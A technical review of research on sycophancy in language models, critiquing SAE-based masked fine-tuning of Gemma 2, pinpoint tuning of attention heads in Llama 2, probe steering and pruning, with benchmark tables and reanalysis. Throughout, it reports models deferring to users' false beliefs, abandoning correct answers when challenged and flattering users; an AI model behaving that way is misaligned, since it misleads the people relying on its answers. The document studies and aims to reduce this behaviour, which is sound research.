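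The size of a probe weight also depends on how large its feature tends to be. If the first feature typically reaches 1 and the second reaches 5, they contribute 2 and −5 to the score, and decoding these contributions instead of the weights gives (−1.4, 1.2, −4.0). The third coordinate now ranks first. Scale matters particularly when a ranking pools several layers. Lieberum and colleagues report that the size of activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and their released SAEs work on activations without rescaling. A layer with small activations needs larger probe weights to contribute as much, so it would be overrepresented in the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features first.

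They ranked the decoded entries of all the selected layers together by absolute value and selected the largest until they made up 20 per cent of the summed absolute values. This took 3.2 per cent of the entries in the 2B model and 2.8 per cent in the 9B model. The rest stayed frozen. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the share of the sum beyond a cut-off of t standard deviations would be exp(−t²/2). The largest 3.2 per cent would lie beyond t = 2.14 and hold 10 per cent of the sum, and reaching 20 per cent would take 7 per cent of the entries. The actual entries are therefore about twice as concentrated as normally distributed ones, though differences in scale between layers could explain some of this.

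### Coordinates, not hidden neurons

O'Brien and colleagues call the selected entries neurons, but they are almost certainly residual coordinates. The decoded vector is the same length as the MLP block's input, which has 2,304 entries in the 2B model, while the block has 9,216 hidden neurons. For each selected index i, they trained column i of the up and gate projections and row i of the down projection. In PyTorch, the usual software for such models, each column of a weight matrix corresponds to one input and each row to one output. Column i of the up and gate projections therefore holds the weights from coordinate i to all 9,216 hidden neurons, and row i of the down projection holds the weights from those neurons back to coordinate i.

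Some programs store matrices the other way round, and then the same description would fit hidden neuron i. But an index taken from a decoded vector would only reach the first 2,304 hidden neurons, and the score at that index would be unrelated to the neuron it selected. The code would settle the question. O'Brien and colleagues said they would release it once their paper was accepted at a NeurIPS workshop, but they don't seem to have done so, and there seems to be no later version or independent replication.

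If the entries are coordinates, the mask for the 2B model selects about 660 of them over nine layers, so about 18 million weights are trained, or 0.7 per cent of the model. Although this share is small, the edit can change how every hidden neuron in those layers responds, because about 3 per cent of each neuron's weights are trained. Without a privileged basis, there is also little reason to expect sycophancy to line up with single coordinates.

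The mask may restrict training less than it appears to. Row i of the down projection has 9,216 trainable weights, one for each hidden neuron, so training can make coordinate i respond to almost any combination of hidden neurons, including one that is active only when a user states a false belief. The mask mainly limits where the block can write the result. A randomly chosen coordinate would have the same freedom, so it is quite possible that random coordinates would have worked as well.

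It is also unclear which vectors the SAEs processed. O'Brien and colleagues describe encoding the input to the MLP block, but Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP SAEs on the block's output, after Gemma's final rescaling. If O'Brien's group fed inputs to these SAEs, the features would not have had their usual meanings. If they used outputs, the decoded vector points to coordinates that the block writes to. That is a sensible reason to train the rows of the down projection, but a poor one to train the columns of the up and gate projections, which read the same coordinates before the block has written anything there.

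A smaller worry is that the SAEs were trained on the base models, not the instruction-tuned ones. Lieberum and colleagues tested residual-stream SAEs, but not MLP SAEs, on the instruction-tuned 9B model. SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the instruction-tuned model's activations almost as well as SAEs trained on that model, judged by the effect on its predictions.

### The loss

During the masked training, O'Brien and colleagues minimised

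L = L_model + α D_KL + β H(p)

L_model is the ordinary loss on the desired answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of an untouched copy, and is meant to prevent unnecessary changes. H(p) is the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Training rewards confident predictions if β is positive and less confident ones if it is negative. The values of α and β are not in the paper.

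On a loaded prompt, the first two terms of the loss oppose each other, because the untouched copy tends to be sycophantic. Suppose the untouched copy has a 90 per cent probability of agreeing with the user and a 10 per cent probability of disagreeing. Suppose also that the desired answer is to disagree, α is 1 and β is 0. If the trained model doesn't change, the loss is 2.30. If its probability of agreeing falls to 10 per cent, the loss is 1.86. The loss is 1.20 at 50 per cent and lowest at about 52 per cent, so in this example the model would still agree about half the time, and training it for longer would not help.

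We can't tell how closely the real training resembled this without knowing α. But the extra terms make it harder to attribute any result to the choice of coordinates, because every run includes them.

### What the tests showed

Syco-Bench has four tests. They measure how much more a model sides with the user than with a friend ("picking sides"), how far its position follows the user's ("mirroring"), how much it prefers an idea because the user had it ("attribution bias"), and how readily it accepts delusional statements. Higher scores mean more sycophancy. Open-Ended Sycophancy has 53 questions, each with a sycophantic and a neutral answer to choose from. NLP, POLI and PHIL contain questions about language technology, politics and philosophy, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers the answer that suits the user.

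O'Brien and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. One trains the model on synthetic examples in which the user's view has no bearing on the correct answer, and the other, pinpoint tuning, trains selected attention heads. They also ran a variant of their own method that selects coordinates with a probe on raw activations. These are the results for the 2B model:

| Test | Untrained | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning | Raw probe | SAE probe |
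|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking sides | −0.28 | −1.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Mirroring | 4.39 | −0.36 | 4.34 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Attribution bias | 0.53 | −0.74 | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Delusion acceptance | 2.90 | 3.52 | 2.50 | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| Open-ended, sycophantic (%) | 37.04 | 48.15 | 37.04 | 44.44 | 37.04 |
| Open-ended, neutral (%) | 69.23 | 50.00 | 69.23 | 53.85 | 61.54 |
| NLP (%) | 91.26 | 49.25 | 89.81 | 50.32 | 50.00 |
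| POLI (%) | 50.22 | 49.14 | 50.12 | 86.41 | 79.60 |
| PHIL (%) | 90.35 | 79.65 | 90.41 | 53.98 | 50.15 |

And for the 9B model:

| Test | Untrained | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking sides | 1.21 | −0.89 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Mirroring | 4.25 | 5.22 | 3.64 | 1.51 | 1.80 |
| Attribution bias | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Delusion acceptance | 3.00 | 3.55 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 3.43 |
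| Open-ended, sycophantic (%) | 33.33 | 40.74 | 33.33 | 29.63 | 44.44 |
| Open-ended, neutral (%) | 69.23 | 46.15 | 69.23 | 69.23 | 69.23 |
| NLP (%) | 98.59 | 98.60 | 98.69 | 79.88 | 83.36 |
| POLI (%) | 74.20 | 74.59 | 73.95 | 92.18 | 86.13 |
| PHIL (%) | 98.71 | 98.73 | 99.34 | 69.56 | 60.81 |

The SAE method did best on NLP and PHIL, where agreement fell by about 40 points in the 2B model and by 15 and 38 points in the 9B model. Mirroring also fell clearly in both. These tests look quite unlike the training examples, which were free-form answers to factual questions, so the training had some effect out of distribution.

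On POLI, however, agreement rose by 29 points in the 2B model and by 12 in the 9B model, according to the tables. O'Brien and colleagues write that agreement fell, and they list POLI among the benchmarks on which their method matches or beats the best existing ones, although their method did worse there than both earlier methods. The text and the tables would agree if the POLI column held the percentage of neutral answers. That seems unlikely, because the 9B model before fine-tuning would then have sided with the user on only 26 per cent of the political questions, against 99 per cent of those in the other two sets.

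The training data may have taught the models something about facts that doesn't carry over to opinions. Pandey found that agreement with contested opinions and with false factual claims uses many of the same attention heads in Gemma 2, but that the directions these heads write are nearly perpendicular. This could explain a failure on opinions in general, but not why POLI went the opposite way from NLP and PHIL, which also ask for opinions.

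The paper also reports an improvement on Open-Ended Sycophancy that its tables don't show. The percentages imply 27 sycophantic cases and 26 neutral ones. In the 2B model, the SAE method left the sycophantic cases at 10 of 27 and lowered the neutral ones from 18 to 16 of 26. In the 9B model, it raised the sycophantic cases from 9 to 12. Differences of two or three questions could easily be chance, but they don't suggest an improvement. Attribution bias rose slightly in the 2B model, although the paper reports that it fell, and both models accepted delusional statements more readily than before. A model that has learned not to mention the user's beliefs might well do worse on delusions, because a good answer has to address them.

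The comparison with earlier methods is hard to interpret because each method used different training data. In the 9B model, neither earlier method changed the NLP and PHIL scores by more than a point, so a small improvement is enough to beat them there. In the 2B model, training on synthetic data lowered the NLP score as far as the SAE method did and gave lower scores on three of the four Syco-Bench tests. Some of those scores are negative, which suggests that the model trained on synthetic data had begun to favour whoever disagreed with the user.

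### What a score of 50 per cent means

After training, the 2B model agreed with the user on 50.00 per cent of the NLP questions and 50.15 per cent of the PHIL questions. If half the users hold each view, a model that gives the same opinion whatever the user's view will score about 50 per cent, which is the desired result. But so will a model that picks at random, or one that always picks option (A) if the flattering answer is equally often (A) and (B). An exact 50.00 would be slightly surprising from random choices over thousands of questions. Always picking (A) would produce it in a balanced set, and so would consistent opinions if each question appears with equal numbers of users on each side.

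The POLI scores suggest that answer format may affect the results. The untrained 2B model already scored 50.22 there, while it deferred to users on nine questions out of ten in the other two sets. It's hard to see why such a model would have independent views only on politics. Perhaps it gave nearly the same letter to every political question, and its POLI score got worse because training disturbed this habit and exposed an existing tendency to agree. If so, the scores of 50 on NLP and PHIL might come from a similar habit that training created. The loss could contribute to this, because a model that finds both answers about equally likely, as in the example with α = 1, will choose according to small influences such as the order of the options.

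All this is inference, since O'Brien and colleagues report only the percentages. They could settle much of it by counting how often the model chose each letter, then swapping the options and checking whether its choice follows the text or stays with the letter. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) select their questions with a similar check in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They swap the correct answer's letter with that of each wrong answer in turn, and keep a question only if the model follows the correct text every time. For opinion questions, one could also present the same question from users with opposite views and count how often the answer changes.

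The 9B scores of 83.36 on NLP and 60.81 on PHIL are easier to interpret, because a model that always chose the same letter or chose at random would not get them on a balanced set. If the model follows the user on a share s of the questions and agrees by chance on half of the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/2. On that simple assumption, the share of questions on which it follows the user fell from 97 to 22 per cent for PHIL and from 97 to 67 per cent for NLP, but rose from 48 to 72 per cent for POLI.

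### Two sets of coordinates with similar results

The variant with the raw probe was meant to show the value of the SAE, but neither version had a consistent advantage. In the 2B model, the SAE version did better on most tests, though only by a third of a point on NLP. In the 9B model, the raw version did better on mirroring, attribution bias, delusion acceptance, the sycophantic half of Open-Ended Sycophancy and NLP, while the SAE version did better on picking sides, POLI and PHIL.

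The variant is more interesting as a partial test of whether it matters which coordinates are trained. It used the same data and layers, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the two probes gave their largest weights to quite different coordinates. Both versions still lowered NLP and PHIL, and both raised POLI in both models. If training different coordinates gives the same pattern, including the odd rise in POLI, the data and the loss probably account for much of the effect.

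But both sets came from a probe for sycophancy, so the test can't show how an arbitrary set would have done. The sets may also have differed in size. The raw probe's weights have no large outliers, and if they are roughly normal, taking 20 per cent of the total weight would select about 7 per cent of the coordinates instead of 3 per cent.

The paper has no random-mask control, which would answer the question directly. It also lacks a full fine-tuning run on the same data, repeated runs with different random seeds, and error bars on the benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues warn about catastrophic forgetting but ran no benchmark of general knowledge or reasoning. They also didn't check whether the trained models contradict users who are right. In one of the two abstracts that NeurIPS lists for the paper, they claim that the method "avoids distributional shift", meaning unintended changes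 to the model's other outputs. They don't measure this in the paper, and the claim doesn't appear in the other abstract.

### Where sycophancy sits in Gemma 2

O'Brien and colleagues never ablated the coordinates they selected, so their only evidence that these coordinates produce sycophancy is the probe's accuracy and the effect of training. Other researchers have intervened directly in Gemma 2, mostly on attention heads.

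Pandey ranked the 208 heads of the instruction-tuned 2B model by how much their output differs between a user proposing a wrong answer and a user proposing a right one. He made a second ranking from plain true and false statements, with no user involved. The two rankings shared thirteen of their top fifteen heads. When he set the output of these thirteen to zero, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed, going from 69 to 70 per cent. Measured in logits, the shift towards agreement was 3.91 for the thirteen heads, 0.61 for random heads with output matrices of the same size, and 0.22 for heads chosen entirely at random.

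These heads differ strongly between sycophantic and honest contexts, so a probe would presumably single them out, yet they help this model resist the user. Neither a probe's accuracy nor the size of its weights can distinguish a component that causes sycophancy from one that reduces it. Such heads may even play different roles in different models. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the heads that Pandey found in the same way lowered sycophancy by 61 points.

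He also trained the 2B model against sycophancy with LoRA, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Sycophancy fell from 52 to 28 per cent, but a probe for sycophancy transferred to false statements as well as it had before. Training had changed the model's behaviour but left the signal that the probe detects more or less intact. O'Brien and colleagues do not report running their own probe again after training to check whether the same had happened.

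Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest how the user's opinion reaches the MLP blocks. They copied activations from a run without an opinion into a run with one, layer by layer and head by head. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of early attention heads brings the opinion to the last token of the prompt, and later heads then retrieve the answer that the opinion favours. They found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, but with the opinion spread over more heads. An MLP block after these heads could therefore predict sycophancy very well just because it receives the opinion from them.

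They also found that the most important heads depend partly on how the user applies pressure. In the Llama model, eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter. Eight also stayed the same when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had answered correctly, but only four did when the user just expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"). All of O'Brien's loaded prompts apparently contain a stated belief, and none of the tests covers a longer conversation, so the correction may not extend to a user who keeps asking "Are you sure?" without stating a belief.

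These results don't rule out a role for the MLP blocks. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to a single MLP weight matrix in each, and reports that shrinking the direction this matrix amplifies most makes the model less sycophantic without any training. If one matrix is enough, a mask spread over nine or eleven layers is much wider than it needs to be. The results on heads and on MLP blocks could both be right if attention brings in the user's opinion and an MLP block turns it into agreement. Testing that would require intervening on both in the same model and on the same prompts.

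## Sycophancy attention heads in Llama 2

O'Brien and colleagues compared their method with pinpoint tuning, which selects what to train by intervening in the model instead of using a probe. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents pinpoint tuning for attention heads, mainly in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. It also includes a random-mask control, which the Gemma 2 experiments lack.

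Chen and colleagues wanted to stop the models from giving in when a user doubts their answers. In the test, the model answers a factual question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model responds, and the user asks for a final answer. The questions come from SycophancyEval, a benchmark built from five collections of general-knowledge, science and mathematics questions. Llama-2-13B first answered 2,393 of them correctly. It apologised for a mistake in 99.92 per cent of these cases and changed 1,941 of the correct answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues define the model's confidence as the share of correct answers for which it does not apologise (0.08 per cent), and its truthfulness as the share of correct answers it keeps (18.89 per cent).

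### Path patching

Path patching is a form of activation patching that isolates the direct effect of one component. It needs two conversations that differ as little as possible. In the reference conversation, the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The counterfactual conversation replaces "don't" with "do".

Chen and colleagues ran the model on both and stored the output of every attention head. They then ran the reference conversation again, but gave one head its output from the counterfactual conversation and held all the other heads at their reference outputs. Only the MLP blocks could react to the change. Finally, they compared the model's scores for the first token of "Apologies" and the first token of "Yes, I'm sure":

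F = y(Apologies) / (y(Apologies) + y(Yes))

A head's importance is the relative change in F, averaged over many conversations. If F falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the change is −5 per cent. The largest effects mentioned for Llama-2-13B are 5.1 per cent for a head in layer 31 and 3.8 per cent for one in layer 16. About 4 per cent of the model's 1,600 heads had a noticeable effect.

Path patching to the output holds the other heads fixed, so it misses heads that work by passing information to later heads. It would probably undervalue heads like the early ones that Chen, Ying and colleagues found to bring in a user's stated opinion. The measure F also covers only the first word of the reply, so it finds heads that start an apology, which may not be the heads that change the answer.

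### Knocking out the heads

As a check, Chen and colleagues ablated the heads one after another, starting with the most important, by replacing each head's output with its average over the counterfactual conversations. Llama-2-13B's apology rate fell from 100 to 18 per cent, and its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30 per cent to 40 or 44 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy before the challenge was 49 per cent, so the ablation recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy lost after the challenge.

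This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the located heads affect the behaviour. It doesn't show that only these heads do, because the study didn't knock out random heads for comparison. The located heads also have other functions. They gave 46 per cent of their attention to the user's challenge, compared with 15 per cent for other heads, and the remaining 54 per cent to the rest of the conversation.

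### Training 64 heads

Chen and colleagues then trained the 64 most important heads, which contain 168 million weights, or 1.3 per cent of the model. In some of the training conversations, the model gives a correct answer and stands by it when the user objects. In others it gives a wrong answer, then apologises and explains the right one. Without the second kind, the model could reduce its loss by never backing down.

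These are the results for Llama-2-13B, including 64 randomly chosen heads. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is the KL divergence from the untrained model on ordinary web text.

| Training | Confidence (%) | Truthfulness (%) | First answers correct (%) | Final answers correct (%) | GSM8K (%) | KL shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 18.89 | 48.96 | 30.34 | 33.89 | – |
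| All weights | 61.55 | 84.06 | 34.27 | 32.12 | 25.32 | 0.0476 |
| 64 located heads | 71.92 | 86.72 | 46.99 | 47.55 | 35.48 | 0.0026 |
| 64 random heads | 60.11 | 74.05 | 49.49 | 45.90 | – | – |
| LoRA | 70.04 | 79.66 | – | – | 37.91 | – |
| LoRA on located heads | 86.33 | 86.21 | – | – | 36.92 | – |

Pinpoint tuning of 64 heads left the model with almost 48 per cent of its final answers correct, while full fine-tuning left it with 32 per cent, hardly more than the untrained model. Full fine-tuning scored less than three points below pinpoint tuning on truthfulness, but truthfulness is measured only on answers that were initially correct, and full fine-tuning cut those from 49 to 34 per cent.

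Full fine-tuning may not have to do this much damage. It lowered Qwen-7B's GSM8K score only from 50.80 to 50.04, while pinpoint tuning lowered it to 49.28. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. But they also fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Llama, and a lower rate might have prevented the damage to Llama too. Some of the losses may also come from answers in the wrong format. After full fine-tuning, Mistral-7B scored 8 per cent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score about 50 per cent.

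The LoRA results cast doubt on whether preserving general ability requires locating specific components. LoRA on the whole network scored higher than pinpoint tuning on GSM8K and slightly higher on StrategyQA (65.98 against 65.33). It was less effective against sycophancy, with a truthfulness of 79.66, but restricting it to the located heads raised truthfulness to 86.21. This supports the choice of heads, although Chen and colleagues didn't try LoRA on random heads.

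### Random heads do most of the work

The random-mask control trained five random sets of 64 heads. Their truthfulness averaged 74.05 per cent, with a spread of 4.73, compared with 18.89 per cent for the untrained model. Training random heads therefore produced 55 of the 68 points that pinpoint tuning gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on using the located heads.

The located heads scored above the random average by 2.7 times the spread of the random sets, and 32 of them reached 76.77, about the same as 64 random heads. Some of this advantage may come from the layers rather than the individual heads, because the random sets were drawn from the whole model. The gap in final answers is small, at 47.55 per cent against 45.90 for the random sets, which had a spread of 1.44. The random sets also did less harm to first answers. Chen and colleagues report no GSM8K scores or KL shifts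 for the random heads, so they don't show that the choice of heads protects other abilities.

They repeated the path patching after pinpoint tuning and found that the most important heads had lost much of their effect. The effect of the head in layer 16, for example, fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent. It would be interesting to repeat this on the models in which randomly chosen heads were trained. If the original heads still pushed towards an apology there, the randomly chosen heads must have learned to counteract them.

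The untrained model kept 18.89 per cent of the 48.96 per cent of answers it first had right, which accounts for 9.2 points of its final accuracy. The other 21.1 points must come from wrong first answers that it corrected when challenged, which is 41 per cent of all its wrong first answers. The same calculation gives 13 per cent after pinpoint tuning, 18 per cent with random heads and 5 per cent after full fine-tuning. Some of the original 41 per cent was luck, since a model that nearly always switches will sometimes land on the right option. Still, training seems to have had the side effect of making the models less likely to change their answers in general, although the training data included wrong answers to retract.

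### From doubt to opinions

To see whether the training worked on other inputs, Chen and colleagues used the NLP, PHIL and POLI questions, which O'Brien and colleagues later used for Gemma 2. The figures are the percentage of answers that match the user's view:

| Training | NLP | PHIL | POLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.67 | 95.04 | 70.09 | 83.46 |
| All weights | 81.99 | 94.32 | 66.33 | 80.73 |
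| 64 located heads | 83.99 | 94.14 | 66.25 | 81.29 |

The paper presents this as evidence of generalisation, but a two-point fall is very small next to the 68-point gain in truthfulness. If the test used about a thousand questions in all, as the paper seems to report, each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so even the direction of the change is not quite certain.

The choice of heads can't be the main reason for this, because full fine-tuning could change every weight and did only half a point better. The training itself didn't transfer to the test questions. In the training conversations, the user doubts a factual answer without proposing another, and the model learns to recheck its previous answer. In the test questions, the user describes their views and asks for an opinion, so the model has no previous answer to recheck and there is no correct answer to return to. A fair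 test of the located heads would require training both versions on data that does transfer.

Some of the heads located with "Are you sure?" may be the wrong ones for opinions. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, responses to bare doubt and to a proposed answer rely on largely different early heads. The heads' effects in the two cases correlate at only 0.27, and some heads reduce agreement when the user proposes an answer but increase it when the user only expresses doubt. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of these heads, which suggests that the heads suppress that answer when the user expresses doubt.

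*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that patching a single layer can lower or raise a Llama model's sycophancy towards stated opinions. Copying the layer's activations from a prompt without an opinion into one with an opinion lowered sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse raised it to 47 per cent. But a layer contains many heads, so this result is little help in choosing which ones to train.

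Expressing doubt may also be a poor way to find sycophancy heads in Gemma 2. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the 9B model changed its answer on only 0.8 per cent of questions when the user only expressed doubt, which left them twelve examples, too few to analyse. If O'Brien and colleagues located their heads with the original prompt, this could help explain why pinpoint tuning had so little effect on Gemma 2.

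### Where probes can steer

Genadi and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of challenge but used probes to find the heads. For each type of component, they compared steering along the probe's direction with steering along a random one. These are the percentages of correct first answers that the models abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
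|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP block, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP block, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In the MLP blocks, steering along the probe's direction worked no better than steering along a random one, even though the probe was highly accurate. Steering several MLP layers at once also made the models less accurate and sometimes incoherent. Steering a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, worked much better, at least in Llama, where it halved the sycophancy rate. Steering these heads along random directions lowered the rate by nine points, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

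The evidence from Gemma is weak. All these percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the TruthfulQA collection. If the test set was that size, steering reduced abandoned answers in Gemma from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be chance, and in Llama from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84.

Steering did not make the models more stubborn in the way pinpoint tuning apparently did. On the same assumption about the test set, Llama corrected 20 of its 79 wrong first answers without steering and 18 of 80 with it, while Gemma's corrections rose from 19 of 78 to 29 of 74. A steered model can also apologise and still give the right answer. In one example from the paper, Gemma writes that the user was "absolutely correct to question me", apologises, and then repeats its correct answer about dinosaurs. A search for heads that produce the word "Apologies" would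 count this as a failure.

Genadi and colleagues tested transfer by applying the same steering to two other collections, MMLU and ARC. In Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU but only from 52.4 to 51.5 on ARC. In Llama, it fell from 63.9 to 58.8 on MMLU and from 53.4 to 46.7 on ARC. A system prompt did slightly better than steering for Llama on MMLU, lowering the rate to 58.3. Steering still worked on new questions, but less well. The tests apparently didn't vary the kind of pressure, so they don't show whether the same heads matter when a user states an opinion.

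### One behaviour or several

Sycophancy may be a name for several behaviours with different causes inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared repeating a user's false claim, repeating a true one, and praising the user. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations without it from the average activations with it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

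Steering along the direction for false agreement changed false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and changed each of the other two behaviours by no more than 1.0 point on average. The behaviours were less cleanly separated in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering along the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and the more affected of the other two behaviours by 7.9 points.

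These results support treating flattery and agreement separately, but the distinction between true and false agreement is harder to interpret. The experiment used only questions the model could answer, so the model almost never agreed with a false claim before steering. The experiment therefore mainly shows that steering can selectively add sycophancy rather than remove it. The two kinds of agreement also differ only in whether the claim is true, so the direction that separates them may represent falsehood in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

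Other evidence on that relation is mixed. Pandey patched heads one at a time, once for sycophancy and once for lying on unrelated content, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.49 to 0.93 in three models. Chen, Ying and colleagues object that his original search compared right opinions with wrong ones, so it probably found heads that track truth rather than opinion. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work. About a third of the top heads were the same, but the directions within the heads pointed slightly away from each other. Steering along the truthful direction made both first and final answers more accurate but did not reduce the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. The same heads can evidently contribute to both behaviours through different directions, so training a whole head could change both.

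A more practical worry is that sycophancy shares a mechanism with something useful. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user's false belief is a special case of revising an answer in light of new information. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would raise the loss on sycophantic answers. After excluding weights that mattered for ordinary answers, they zeroed the top 1,000, about one in ten million of the weights they could choose from in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The examples they used to choose the weights included both bare doubt and specific wrong suggestions.

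Sycophancy fell on new questions, on a previously unused collection, and under new forms of pressure, while general abilities hardly changed. The effect transferred much more broadly than that of pinpoint tuning, though still within factual questions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's work or validation of a user's moral views.

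However, the pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when their own answer was wrong. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the sycophancy search. Repeating the sycophancy search on fresh samples reproduced 70 to 85 per cent of its weights, so the two sets overlap substantially but are not identical.

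This does not necessarily contradict the finding that one can steer false agreement without affecting true agreement. In the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the model already got the true claims right, so it could agree with them without changing its answer. A test for this side effect has to start from questions that the model gets wrong and give it a good reason to change its answer.

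## Whether sparse autoencoder features cause behaviour

Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy almost perfectly with a probe on the MLP blocks, but steering those blocks along the probe's direction worked no better than steering them in a random direction. The SAE features from which O'Brien and colleagues chose their neurons may likewise predict sycophancy without causing it. Those features helped a probe detect sycophancy, but nobody amplified or removed them to see whether sycophancy changed. Other researchers have run such tests on SAE features, mostly features for topics and often in Gemma 2.

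### Raising a feature

The best evidence that features cause behaviour comes from experiments in which a researcher raises one feature's activation and the model starts writing about the topic in that feature's label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, did this in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Their labels were tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and how well this share predicted the tag. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the model's next token, then kept the 50 best pairs.

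They then gave the model 20 general instructions for each pair, such as a request for a poem. While the model wrote, they held the feature at a high value α on every token:

x_edited = x + (α − z_i) d_i

Here z_i is the feature's normal strength and d_i is its decoder vector. The edit leaves the rest of the activation vector x unchanged, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct.

GPT-4o rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the topic, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. An answer that just repeats "baseball" gets 2 for the topic but 0 for fluency, so it scores 0 overall. This scoring method comes from *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of α from 100 to 575, chose the best for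 each feature, and used different instructions for the final scoring.

Raising the feature scored almost as well on the topic rating as a prompt telling the model to include the topic. Its overall score was lower than prompting's, so steering must have reduced fluency or adherence to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. Still, the labels came from text given to the model, while the test used text it generated, so the labelling didn't guarantee success. The result is good evidence that these directions can produce their topics.

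The experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses these features to produce the behaviour, because it also raised each feature on tokens where the feature would have been inactive. Removing an unwanted behaviour requires the opposite test, turning features off, which is rarer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions two successes by other researchers. In one, SAE features helped to remove a bias from a classifier. In the other, ablating features worked better than simpler methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. Each studied a single example in detail. A third group tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons by holding related features at fixed strengths, but simpler methods worked better.

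Sycophancy is also more like a way of responding than a topic. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, comes closer to this by steering which of seven kinds of question Llama 3.1 8B generates about a debate topic, including questions about causes, consequences and evidence. Morise combined several features, choosing them by their calculated effect on how often each of the SAE's features would be active. Another model classified the questions and rated their fluency and form from 0 to 5.

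At the best steering strength, more than 90 per cent of the questions were of the intended kind for four of the seven kinds. The lowest figure was about 60 per cent, far above the 14 per cent expected by chance. Fluency fell as the strength rose, but in Gemma 2 9B steering beat a prompt on five of the seven kinds even among settings with a fluency and form rating of at least 4.9. Features can therefore affect more than the topic, at least when a researcher chooses a set of them for its combined effect.

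### Detecting an input and driving an output

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder determines what the feature adds to the model's activations. The inputs that activate a feature can be only weakly related to what it adds. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure this relationship by projecting a feature's decoder vector directly onto the model's vocabulary and listing the twenty tokens with the highest logits. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

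The output score measures whether raising the feature makes the model write one of the listed tokens. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the largest feature activation to the feature being tested. They then take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it. If "hair" goes from almost zero to first place with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

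One example is a feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Raising it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

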